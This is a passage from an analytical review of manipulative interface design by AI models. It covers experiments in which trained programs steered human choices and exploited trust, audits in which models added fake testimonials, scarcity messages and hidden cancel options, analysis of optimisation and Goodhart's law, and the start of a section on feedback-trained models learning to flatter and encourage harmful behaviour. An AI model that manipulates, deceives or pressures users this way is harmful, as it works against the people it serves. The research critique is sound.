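All of these experiments concern text, though Bogliacino and colleagues come closer to testing a visual interface. One version of their offer combined the emotional message with a picture matched to the participant's personality, showing friends watching television together for extroverts and one person relaxing alone for introverts. Among people who took their time, this version produced 3.8 points more inconsistent choices than the message alone. That difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 10. The message-only version had no picture, so even a clear increase might have come from having a picture rather than from matching it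 to personality.

Manipulative designs often have a substantial average effect, but using personal data has added only a small or uncertain amount wherever researchers have isolated its effect. A generated interface could tailor far more than a picture, including the order of options, the defaults and the timing of requests. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Training one model to steer another

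Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used no personality profiles. They built a system that learned to steer people from records of how others had behaved, in three steps:

1. They collected choices from people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from the previous ones. This network served as a simulated player.
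2. They froze the simulated player and trained a second program against it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score. The program controlled part of the game and scored whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training it on real people would have taken far too many rounds.
3. They let the trained program run the game for new participants.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a happy face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The program had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could only choose when the rewards came. The researchers trained the simulated player on data from 484 people and tested the program on 157 others. The new participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

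Simulations suggest that the program first rewarded the target square until the player settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them. For players who tended to switch back after an unrewarded try at the other square, the program appears to have placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

The program needed a good model of human choice to do this. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm got simulated human players to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the version trained on human data.

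In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program chose when the rare shapes appeared, without changing how many there were. It received no information about the individual player, yet 139 new participants made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

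In the third game, a human investor had 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. One program, trained to earn as much as possible, played the trustee with 209 people. It made generous repayments at first, cut them once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers trained another program to even out the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. The same method could therefore work for or against the player's interests, depending on the goal the program was trained to pursue.

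Later work supports the result for the first game. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein ran a competition to bias people's choices, reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, mathematical models did better than psychological intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when a player strayed. The competition had 3,521 participants, who each made 100 choices.

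These games are very different from a cancellation page. Players had no reason to prefer one square to the other, whereas a customer who wants to cancel has already decided. The program controlled the rewards and got immediate feedback over many rounds, while most people cancel a given subscription once. Dezfouli and colleagues also did not compare a program that tracked the individual with one that didn't in the same game, so their results don't show how much tailoring increased the effect.

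The training method would be easier to transfer than the success rates, because it needs only records of ordinary behaviour, which a streaming service already logs. But Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a simulated player may predict badly in situations unlike those in its training data. In their task, which had only two squares, real people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% in simulation. A model of customers trained on a few fixed cancellation pages would have to predict how people react to thousands of layouts that none of them had ever seen.

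## Do models add manipulative designs without being asked?

The experiments in the previous section tested designs that researchers had deliberately made manipulative. The published studies of whether models add such designs without being asked all concern design-time generation. Researchers collected web code from models, inspected it, and found many manipulative designs, though the number depends considerably on the instructions the models received and on what the researchers counted as manipulative.

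### A shoe shop that wanted more sales

The first evidence came from *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 20 people online to build web pages for a fictitious shop. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Ten people made a product page for the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu", and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then went back to ChatGPT twice to ask for a page that would bring in more buyers or more subscribers.

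The researchers wanted the model to make the design decisions, so they discarded sessions in which people mentioned particular buttons or colours, told ChatGPT to highlight or remove something, or used words such as "force". The remaining sessions contained requests like "we need to get more people to buy our product".

Of the 20 first pages, 14 contained no manipulative design. After the two requests for more sales or sign-ups, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Together, the final pages had 18 discounts, 11 limited-time messages and 11 endorsements or testimonials, although the shop had never had a customer. One of them had a table that listed a specific price for the Schu but only a vague price range for its competitors.

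The model mostly did not add manipulative designs when people simply asked for a page, but it did when they asked for more sales, a very ordinary request for a shop. Nobody in the study asked for fake reviews, but fake reviews might increase sales, so whether the model added them "without being asked" is partly a matter of judgment. The study also had no group that asked for two rounds of a different improvement, such as easier reading, so part of the increase may have come from adding more to the page each time. However, ChatGPT's replies suggest that the sales goal contributed. In one, it described its changes as using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof".

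The count includes some debatable items. Krauß and colleagues added four types to the existing taxonomy, including the discount, which was the most common type found, and they call all four arguable. Since the shop was invented, nobody could say whether its discounts were false, and a real shop might honour them. The reviews are harder to excuse, because a shop that published those pages unchanged would be lying to its customers.

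Across the 20 conversations, Krauß and colleagues found one weak warning, that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". This sounds more like concern for the shop than for its customers. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four objected on moral grounds, for example to the fake reviews or the pressure to subscribe.

In a small follow-up, the researchers gave the prompts from five of the sessions to two other models. The final pages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had at most two manipulative designs each, and one page had none. Those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two to six, compared with one to nine from ChatGPT. Gemini sometimes proposed changes without putting them into the code, which lowered its count. One of Claude's replies explicitly warned about law and ethics alongside the "aggressive tactics" it had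 just coded. Five pages per model are too few to rank the models, but they make it unlikely that the problem was limited to ChatGPT.

### A thousand components

A later audit, *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), did not involve people in the prompting. It had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate single parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a shopping cart or a form for cancelling a membership. Every model generated 15 such components under three sets of instructions, six times per set, for a total of 1,080 components.

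The instructions differed only in the system prompt. The baseline prompt favoured nobody. The business prompt added nine rules, including "Maximize sales and revenue" and "Minimize shopping cart abandonment". The user prompt added seven rules about usability, such as giving clear feedback. Four annotators with a background in interaction design then labelled the results by hand, using the taxonomy of five strategies described earlier. A label counted only if at least two annotators agreed on it.

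They found at least one manipulative design in 603 components, or 55.8%, and two or more in 330.

| Instructions | Components with a manipulative design | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User rules | 168 of 360 | 46.7% |
| Baseline | 189 of 360 | 52.5% |
| Business rules | 246 of 360 | 68.3% |

The increase under the business rules was far too large to be chance. The decrease under the user rules could have been chance, so asking for good usability may not have helped at all. The business rules also led to more manipulative designs per component. The total rose from 294 to 504, and most of the additional designs were interface interference.

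The rate of manipulative designs varied less between models than between types of component. It ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 72 banners for current deals contained a manipulative design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups, but only 6.9% of order-tracking displays and 5.6% of search panels did. Any overall rate therefore depends heavily on which components the researchers chose to include.

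For membership cancellation, the rate was 81.9%. Some of the results closely resemble the bad screen in the streaming example. The milder ones listed the benefits the customer would lose. One warned that customers who rejoined later might not get promotional pricing. The most extreme had a "Pause Membership" option and no way to cancel.

### How solid is the 55.8%?

The headline figure combines results from all three sets of instructions, one of which called for sales. The baseline figure of 52.5% is a better measure of manipulative designs that nobody asked for. But even the baseline prompt told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website". If real shops are full of manipulative designs, this instruction encourages models to include them, although Chen and colleagues surely didn't intend that.

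Colour choices that many people would call ordinary web design might account for a large part of the headline figure, but not all of it. The annotators recorded 671 instances of interface interference, and 226 of these were colours meant to stir an emotion, often a vivid red, orange or green on the main button. The paper does not report how many components were labelled manipulative only because of colour, but its totals give a lower limit for the rest. Even if each of the 226 colour choices was the only manipulative design in its component, 377 other components, or 35% of the total, would still contain one.

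Such a button does not necessarily affect users. In the experiments described earlier, on a sales page, fading the option to reject an offer had a clear effect, but highlighting one option did not reliably change which lottery people chose.

The labels also relied on what the models wrote about their own work. Chen and colleagues found that they often could not judge a component by its appearance, so the system prompt asked each model to explain its colours and layout, what makes the component appear, and what users can do with it. If a model wrote that red would "create urgency", that explanation counted against the use of red. Under a definition based on effects, the explanation should not count, because customers never see it and the component affects them in the same way whatever it says.

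The question about triggers is also a problem because it implies that something makes the component appear. This gave a model a reason to describe a pop-up when it might otherwise have put a sign-up form on an ordinary page. The 109 instances of forced registration or sign-in depended largely on such descriptions, for example that the form opens after a non-member adds something to the cart. The code contained no JavaScript, which would normally make the form appear at that moment, so these traps existed only in the description. *Design Theater* (2026) examined 120 interfaces from five generation tools and found widespread mismatches between the reasoning the tools displayed and the screens they built, especially in how the screens worked. So some of the traps might never have reached a finished site, and a harmless explanation might have accompanied a manipulative screen.

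Judging components in isolation could make the figure too high or too low. About two-thirds of the membership sign-ups and half of the account-creation forms had no privacy policy, which the annotators counted as hidden information, though a complete site might have one at the bottom of the page. But a single component has little room for fake testimonials, which were plentiful on the shoe-shop pages, and code without JavaScript cannot run a countdown.

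Chen and colleagues also compare their results with the 2019 crawl of shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the instances in the generated components but 5.6% of those in the crawl. For social engineering, the shares were 14.0% and 91.0%. They conclude that models are more inclined than human designers to steer people by visual means. The comparison can't support this, because the crawl covered only text. The figures are also shares of the instances found in each source, so they don't show how often either source produces each type. We also can't compare the 55.8% with the 11% of sites in the crawl, since Chen and colleagues' annotators also counted colours and layout. A fair comparison would need the same annotators to label both generated components and matching ones from real shops, without knowing which were which.

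### Do different instructions help?

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three other additions to the system prompt. The first was a single sentence instructing the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. The second listed six things such designs do. The third listed twelve human values, including privacy, autonomy, informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control". To save work, they used only six of the components and the two models with the highest and lowest rates in the first study. Each model produced 36 components under each prompt, and the table shows how many contained a manipulative design.

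| Addition to the system prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid" instruction | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Definition of manipulative design | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The values prompt looks best, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant. With 72 components per prompt, the fall from 54.2% to 38.9% has a margin of error of about 16 points, slightly more than the fall itself. Gemini's count halved, while DeepSeek's did not change. Gemini's drop is large enough to be interesting, but anyone who picks the best prompt and the more responsive model after seeing the results will tend to find a drop, even if only by chance. A larger test on Gemini alone could have shown whether the effect was real.

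The usability rules did slightly worse than no rules on this smaller set. Chen and colleagues suggest that good usability and manipulation can look alike. A model following a rule for "high visibility of functions" can produce a glaring sales banner, because the function it makes visible is the purchase.

Under the values prompt, instances of interface interference fell from 43 to 26 and forced action from 15 to 6, but social engineering stayed at 11. The prompt apparently led to calmer colours and more privacy notices, but didn't reduce the pressure tactics. A provider or operator could still use such a prompt as one safeguard among several, but this experiment is weak evidence that it would be enough on its own.

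### When professional designers use the tools

Both studies described so far concern shopping. In *When Designers Meet GenAI*, Ye, Hu and colleagues studied privacy screens and the professionals who might publish them. They asked 17 American interface designers to create designs such as a cookie banner, an account-deletion process or a newsletter sign-up in Figma Make, a tool that turns a written description into a working prototype. Of the 33 completed tasks, 27 produced a screen with a manipulative design.

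The designers had asked for some of these. One designer deliberately hid the "Reject all" option of a cookie banner because a shopping site wants its visitors' data. The researchers also judged strictly, counting it as obstruction when people had to confirm an account deletion several times or re-enter their password. Several designers defended these steps as protection against accidental deletion. Such a step hardly steers anybody if everyone who wants to delete their account still manages it.

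When a model generates an interface at design time, a person can inspect the code before publishing it, but that helps only if the person sees the problem. Thirteen of the 17 designers in the study had never heard of dark patterns. After the researchers explained the term, only four found any in their own screens. The researchers then pointed out examples to the other 13. Five agreed that these were manipulative, two agreed about some of them, and six did not agree. Of the five who agreed, three still wanted to keep the designs. Several designers thought a prominent "Accept" button was good practice, and one said of such contrasts that "we see it everywhere".

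Ye and colleagues then collected 127 prompts that the designers had written and ran each one five times on three tools. Manipulative designs appeared in 64.4% of runs with Figma Make, 66.1% with Lovable and 63.5% with Vercel's V0. The similar rates suggest that no tool had better built-in safeguards than the others. The researchers had chosen tasks in which earlier studies repeatedly found manipulative designs, so the rates apply to high-risk screens, not to interfaces in general.

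To find out which words mattered, the researchers removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and ran it again on Figma Make. Removing any of 26 sentences made manipulative designs more common, and removing any of four made them rarer. For example, one designer had asked for a newsletter sign-up that was "clear, minimal, and easy to complete". The tool preselected the newsletter in two runs out of five with that phrase and in all five without it. With so few runs, some of the 30 effects may be noise. But the connection is obvious in another prompt, which asked for the unsubscribe option as a hyperlink. The tool made it a faint link beside a prominent button for staying subscribed. The designer probably didn't realise that asking for a hyperlink would produce a version of the grey cancellation link.

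### Is the model copying the web?

The usual explanation is that models imitate their training data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text or code from a huge number of examples, many of them web pages. If banners for deals in those examples usually include "Ends soon", the model is likely to write those words when someone requests a banner, even if it has no aim of rushing the customer. Krauß and colleagues propose this cause, and so does the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who told Fast Company Middle East in *ChatGPT was tasked with designing a website* that ChatGPT builds unethical sites because it was "trained with data of unethical websites".

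Models probably imitate marketing advice as well as existing pages. The web contains a great deal of advice on how to raise sales, and ChatGPT's replies in the shoe-shop study explained the psychology behind the designs, which it is unlikely to have learned from page code alone. This would also explain why most of the first pages were clean, since a request for a product page resembles a coding exercise and doesn't call for marketing advice the way a request for more sales does.

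Several findings are consistent with the imitation account but are weak evidence for it. The models put manipulative designs in banners and cancellation forms, where shops have a reason to use them, and largely left search panels alone. A competent designer who had never seen another shop, and who only wanted to increase sales, might choose the same places.

Other findings fit less well with the idea that models imitate existing websites. Messages about low stock and other customers' purchases were very common in the 2019 crawl but rare in the components that Chen and colleagues collected, perhaps because they don't fit naturally in a single component. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 graduate students each used Lovable to build a site for a different real business, and the results fell into roughly a dozen recurring designs. Real websites for bakeries, gyms and consultancies vary more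 than that. Lovable evidently has strong defaults, so if its model imitates, it does so selectively. The selection could come from later training or from the tool's own templates. Many component libraries supply a filled button for the main action and a paler one for the alternative, and a tool that applies these styles to a cookie banner will automatically make "Accept" more prominent.

Some manipulative screens come from programming errors rather than imitation. In one run that Ye and colleagues traced, Figma Make put a transparent "Decline" button with white lettering on a white page, so people could not see it. In another, a designer had told Lovable to give both buttons on a cookie banner the same colour. Lovable logged both as blue, but "Decline" was blue only in dark mode. The site opened in light mode, with "Accept" in vivid blue and "Decline" in white. Both screens count as manipulative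 under a definition based on effects, and removing every dishonest website from the training data would not have prevented them.

The cleanest test of imitation would be to train two small models on nearly the same data. For one model, researchers would replace pages that contain manipulative designs with similar pages that don't. Both models would then receive the same prompts, and annotators would label the results without knowing which model made them. If the model trained on the replacement pages produced far fewer manipulative designs, imitation would be the main cause. A third model, trained without the marketing advice, could show whether the pages or the advice mattered more.

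That would be expensive. A cheaper test would compare a model immediately after pretraining with the same model after its later training, which outsiders can do when a developer releases both versions. If manipulative designs were already common in the earlier version, later training did not create them. The cheapest test would repeat the baseline condition in *Deception at Scale* without the instruction to resemble a real shop. If manipulative designs became much less common, that would suggest that the models imitate shops mainly because the prompt tells them to. None of the studies described here ran these tests, so imitation remains a plausible cause that nobody has isolated from the others.

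### Newer models and live screens

Providers have since replaced the models in these studies with newer ones. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either shopping study on models released this year, or any study that measures manipulative design in live generated interfaces.

The closest recent studies don't test whether models add manipulative designs without being asked. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) presents a detector for manipulative pages. Of the pages it flagged, 91% were manipulative by the researchers' labels, and it found 88% of all the pages labelled manipulative. These figures don't measure how often any particular model produces such pages. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on 720 software-development scenarios and found substantial deception even without added pressure or rewards. Its scenarios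 concern models that present impossible requirements as achievable or help a user who openly asks to conceal something, which is different from adding a grey link that nobody requested.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) is closer to the runtime case. Twenty people compared the same 600 pairs of generated screens and often disagreed about which was better. The researchers used these judgments to predict a new person's taste from a few comparisons, and 12 new users preferred the resulting screens to the alternatives. Like Google's comparison, the study measured only which screens people preferred.

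It is hard to predict whether newer models would do better. Accidents like the invisible button should become rarer as models write more reliable code, and in Google's tests, errors disappeared between an older, smaller model and Gemini 3. Imitation might not decline in the same way, because a more capable model can also produce a more convincing countdown. Chen and colleagues note that the two models in their study built for extended reasoning, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates. But the study covered only four models, and the gap between these two and GPT-4.1 could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence about how newer models would behave.

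One result from Chen and colleagues should carry over fairly well to generated interfaces, because they put the business rules in the system prompt, where an operator would put them. A streaming service that tells its model to "maximize" retention does much the same thing. The effect is unlikely to vanish just because the model composed the screen a few seconds before someone used it.

The user's half of the prompt is less similar to the audit's. In the audit, the user's message only named a component to build. At runtime the message comes from the customer, who may have told the model exactly what they want, such as "cancel my subscription". That might make the model more helpful than it was in the audit, or the operator's instructions might outweigh the customer's request. Krauß and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a shop's website runs a model in the background, gives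 it whatever data the shop has on a visitor, and asks it to make that person more likely to buy. In their own study, participants at least saw the fake reviews before anyone else did, and a few objected.

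## How could optimisation produce a manipulative design nobody chose?

A shop that asks a model to make visitors more likely to buy can also count purchases, change something and count again. Optimisation means repeating that cycle to raise a chosen measure. The measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the business really wants. For example, a streaming service that wants satisfied customers may count how many stay subscribed. A model that imitates the web will produce grey cancel links if they are common there, but optimisation can make them more common because they keep customers subscribed.

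A business can optimise generated interfaces by training the model, by testing variants against each other, or by rewriting the system prompt. These methods give people different chances to notice that a design is becoming manipulative.

### Training the model on reactions

A model's weights are the internal numbers that determine its output. To train a model on people's reactions, a company records what people did after seeing each output, then adjusts the weights to make outputs with better reactions more likely. Live reactions are slow to collect, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and use its predictions to score the first model's outputs.

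Advertisers already optimise generated text for clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the goal as finding the model weights that maximise the expected click-through rate of generated ads (clicks divided by page views). *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model that picked the better-performing of two ads about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained against such a rough score can learn to exploit its errors, and the researchers report a likely case of this. They also had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. A gradual drift towards more pressuring wording would be harder to notice than an increase in length.

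Chatbot developers have used other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions because they are clearly positive and correlate with longer-term measures such as retention. Most answers never get one, but a large service still collects enough of them to train on. According to the paper, developers often start by choosing a signal on "vibes" and check it later. For a chatbot already in public use, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tried many signals but kept only two for selecting training examples: the predicted chances that the user continues the conversation and that the user gives a thumbs-up.

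*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) also gives an example from generated interfaces. The first score used to train an interface generator could favour plausible-looking screens with broken controls. Nobody wanted broken controls, but the score did not reliably penalise them. The researchers found this by comparing the scores with what had changed in the database after someone used the screen.

With this method, people can notice a problem when they choose the signal to optimise or when they test the model before release. After release, nobody can find a preference for grey links by reading the weights.

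### Letting a bandit algorithm pick the page

A bandit algorithm shows several variants and sends more traffic to those that score better. Coframe's *Optimizer methodology*, documentation from a company that sells website optimisation, describes one that also creates new variants:

1. For each page variant, the software counts the visitors who converted, meaning that they did what the business wanted, and those who did not.
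2. It uses these counts to work out a range of plausible conversion rates for each variant, draws one rate at random from each range, and shows the variant with the highest draw. New variants have wide ranges, so they still get some traffic.
3. If a variant's share of traffic falls below a threshold such as 2%, the software removes it, though new variants get a few days' protection.
4. An AI model writes a replacement, using the content and results of earlier variants.

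The model's weights stay the same, and only the set of pages changes. Because the pages are stored, a person could read all of them and see which is performing best. The documented steps don't include such a review, but a business could add one.

This method does not transfer easily to generated interfaces, because it needs many people to see the same variant. Miikkulainen (2020) says in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* that estimating a typical conversion rate of 1–4% takes about 2,000 users per design. A screen that one person sees once shows only whether that person converted. A bandit algorithm for generated interfaces would therefore have to choose between recurring elements, such as layouts, styles or system prompts, and pool the results from the different screens that share each one.

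### Rewriting the system prompt

Software can also rewrite a model's standing instructions, or system prompt, test the new versions on users and keep the best one. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new system prompts. Clinical experts decided which prompts could go to users, and one to three of the approved prompts then ran against the current one for about 48 hours. The main measure was the share of users who came back the next day.

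After eight cycles, next-day retention had risen by an estimated 13.2% relative to the start, with a margin of error from 4.4% to 22.7%. Combining the winning prompts' results would have given 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues corrected for the luck that often helps a prompt win. Only two of the eight cycles produced a clear improvement on their own. This kind of optimisation can therefore make progress through small changes that would look like noise in a single test.

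The researchers also scored every prompt for safety violations and sycophancy. In the fourth cycle, a prompt that encouraged brevity had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current prompt. The rules barred it from promotion. Presumably nobody had asked for flattery, and a test of retention alone would not have excluded the prompt.

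Ash communicates in text, but the method could work for screens too. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already optimises an interface generator's prompt, based on designers' edits rather than users' clicks.

A system prompt is the easiest of these to review because it is written in ordinary language. Ash's reviewers approved or rejected prompts but did not edit them. But a reviewer may not foresee what an instruction will do. "Make the benefits of staying easy to see" sounds harmless, but it could produce a huge "Keep my plan" button, much as a designer's request for a hyperlink produced a faint unsubscribe link in the study by Ye and colleagues. Some methods also give reviewers less information. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) optimises prompts using only each one's overall score, not its individual successes and failures.

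### Why a manipulative screen can win

All three methods can be described in the same way. Let *x* stand for what the system knows about a visitor and their request, and let *π* be the rule that turns *x* into a screen. *M*(*x*, *s*) is the expected value of the proxy when that visitor sees screen *s*, and *G*(*x*, *s*) is how well the screen serves the visitor. Optimisation searches for the rule that makes

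average over *x* of *M*(*x*, *π*(*x*))

as large as possible. *G* does not appear in this expression. If screen B has a higher *M* than screen A for some visitor, B wins, even when its *G* is lower. The system doesn't need a concept of manipulation for this to happen. It only has to be able to produce the manipulative screen, try it or something like it, and record a better result.

Willis concludes in *Deception by Design* that when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms that optimise only for profit will "inevitably" do it. That is too strong for any particular system, since its search might never try a deceptive screen, but the more screens it can try, the more likely it is to try a deceptive one.

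The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Central banks had adopted monetary targets, and the statistical relationships behind them seemed to break down most severely for the quantities chosen as targets. Goodhart said that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. His own account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

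El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. A cancellation screen can score well because it reminds customers of something they value, or because they can't find the way out. Only the first helps the customer, and the second is part of the discrepancy. Picking the highest-scoring screens selects for both. If extreme discrepancies are rare compared with extremely good screens, optimising the proxy still helps. If they are more common, further optimisation becomes useless (the "weak" form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the "strong" form). We can't tell from the mathematics which case applies to cancellation screens, because that depends on how many screens trap people and how much better those screens score.

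*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's "causal" version of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal. For example, satisfied customers tend to stay subscribed, but making the cancel link harder to find keeps people subscribed without satisfying them. Zhu and colleagues defend next-day retention partly because Ash users who engage more also show more improvement in depression symptoms. This is reasonable evidence for choosing the proxy, but it does not show that users who return because of a new prompt also improve.

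### A cancellation screen with two versions

Suppose the streaming service has two cancellation screens. Version A is neutral. Version B applies pressure with a grey cancel link and a countdown on a discount. Of the people who come to cancel, 30% are in a hurry. Version A keeps 20% of all visitors, because some reconsider. Version B keeps 45% of hurried visitors but only 18% of careful ones, perhaps because the pressure annoys them. (All these numbers are invented.)

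| Rule | Hurried visitors kept | Careful visitors kept | All visitors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everyone A | 45% × 0 + 20% = 20% | 20% | 20.0% |
| Show everyone B | 45% | 18% | 26.1% |
| Show B to hurried visitors and A to the rest | 45% | 20% | 27.5% |

When everyone gets A, the service keeps 20% of hurried visitors instead of the 45% it would keep with B. The rule that scores best on the proxy shows B only to people in a hurry. Nobody has to write that rule, because the system can learn it from some sign of hurry, such as fast scrolling, and enough results to show that these visitors respond differently. The other 70% of visitors see nothing wrong, and an employee who checks the page slowly and carefully would probably be among them.

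Some of the customers who stay would have left if they had been well informed and unhindered, which we can call unwanted retention. If it affects 2% of hurried visitors under A and 27% under B, then 18% of them stay willingly under either version, and B's additional 25 points are all unwanted. Across all visitors, that is 7.5 points, which is the whole rise from 20.0% to 27.5% that the service's sales report would show as a success.

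The service could penalise unwanted retentions in the score. If each retained customer adds 1 point and each unwanted retention subtracts *c* points, then 100 hurried visitors produce a score of 20 − 2*c* under A and 45 − 27*c* under B. The two versions tie at *c* = 1, where the penalty for an unwanted retention equals the credit for a retained customer, and A scores higher when *c* is above 1.

This assumes that the service detects every case. If it detects only one in five, the penalty for each detected case must exceed 5, so refunding the customers who complain would be far too little. Willis notes that consumers under-report deception and that official penalties are often too small to deter it. A penalty based on complaints is another proxy, because the system could reduce the penalty by finding screens that trap people without making them complain.

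### How is this different from A/B testing?

In an A/B test, a business shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and keeps the one that does better. Human teams have done this for years and can also end up with manipulative designs by accident. *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) says that designers under pressure to increase engagement may come to treat such designs as normal through familiarity and reuse. In the streaming example, showing everyone B achieves 6.1 of the 7.5 points, and a marketing team could write B in an afternoon. So the objection that generation adds little is correct for a business that tests a few versions of one page.

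Automated search is not new either. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a product that combined and altered page elements over several generations and kept the designs that converted best. On a site that connected people with online courses, designers listed alternatives for nine elements, which made 381,024 possible pages. Ascend tested 111 of them in 60 days, and a separate A/B test confirmed that the best one raised conversions by 43.5%. On another sign-up form, Ascend produced brash, neon designs so often that the designers nicknamed it "the ugly widget generator". One of these designs converted 45% better than the original.

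With Ascend, though, people wrote every alternative, so a false countdown could appear only if somebody had put it on the list, whereas a language model can write one itself. Human effort also limits the search less than it used to. A run of the agents that rewrote Ash's prompt cost about $66 and took roughly an hour. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that changes AI agents made to YouTube's video-ranking system beat 64% of recent manual launches on the main company-wide measure. Those agents changed which videos people saw rather than the design of the screen, but their results show that automated optimisation can compete with a skilled team.

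Generating interfaces also makes it easier to tailor them to visitors. In 2017, Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested that a neural network could choose page elements based on a visitor's location, device and history. The fashion retailer Revolve now uses AI to build a landing page for each click on an ad, and PYMNTS's *Revolve Lifts Revenue per Visit By 50% With AI-Personalized Landing Pages* (2026) reports that revenue per visit rose by half in A/B tests. The pages may just be better at showing people the clothes they clicked on, or they may pressure people into buying, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

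Generated interfaces are also harder to review. Lee and colleagues point out that designers can see only samples of what an interface generator produces. If one screen in 100 is manipulative and a designer checks 50 at random, there is about a 60% chance that they will see no manipulative screens. In an A/B test of two pages, the designer can check both.

### Would a business want to keep its customers' trust?

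A business that depends on repeat customers has a reason to avoid tricks. In the streaming example, lost trust works like the penalty, and A wins if keeping a customer who wanted to leave eventually costs the business more than it earns. This protects customers when they notice the trick, can easily leave, and do so before the business decides which version won. Ash's tests lasted about two days, so a customer who discovers an unwanted charge three months later would not affect the result.

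Measuring retention over a longer period does not always expose a manipulative design. A subscriber who couldn't find the cancel link may keep paying for a year, which would count as successful long-term retention. Better measures would include whether people still use the service, ask for refunds, or come back after leaving.

People may also prefer clear interfaces, in which case optimisation could make screens more honest. Ash provides some evidence for this. One of its two clearly successful changes was labelled "Honest over agreeable", and the final prompt told the model to respect users' boundaries and not to push conversations deeper than they wanted.

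Similar evidence comes from design-time generation. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, recorded 24 people using 200 generated websites. A model identified usability problems in the recordings, a coding agent fixed them, and the researchers trained two models on the corrected work. They compared four kinds of feedback, and problems found in the recordings led to the sites people rated highest.

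But Li and colleagues gave their participants tasks and looked for whatever got in the way, so their measure rewarded sites that helped people finish. A shop likewise usually gains when its search panel helps customers find what they want, but a service loses money when a customer succeeds in cancelling. Ascend's best designs for the course site also had a clearer main button, and on a cancellation screen the same design search could make "Keep my plan" the clearest thing on the page.

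## What happened when models were trained on people's reactions?

In several experiments, models trained on people's reactions became more flattering or less honest, although nobody had asked for that. Nearly all of this evidence concerns text. As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have trained an interface generator on people's behaviour and then examined its screens for manipulative design. The closest published case is a Netflix homepage that a model lays out for each viewer, and its developers reported no such examination. Any conclusion about generated interfaces therefore depends on how far the text results apply to screens.

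### A chatbot that learned from thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the Meta model held many conversations, and the researchers trained it to answer more as it had in the best-rated ones and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

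They chose four settings in which a user might reward a bad answer.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as to go on gambling | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
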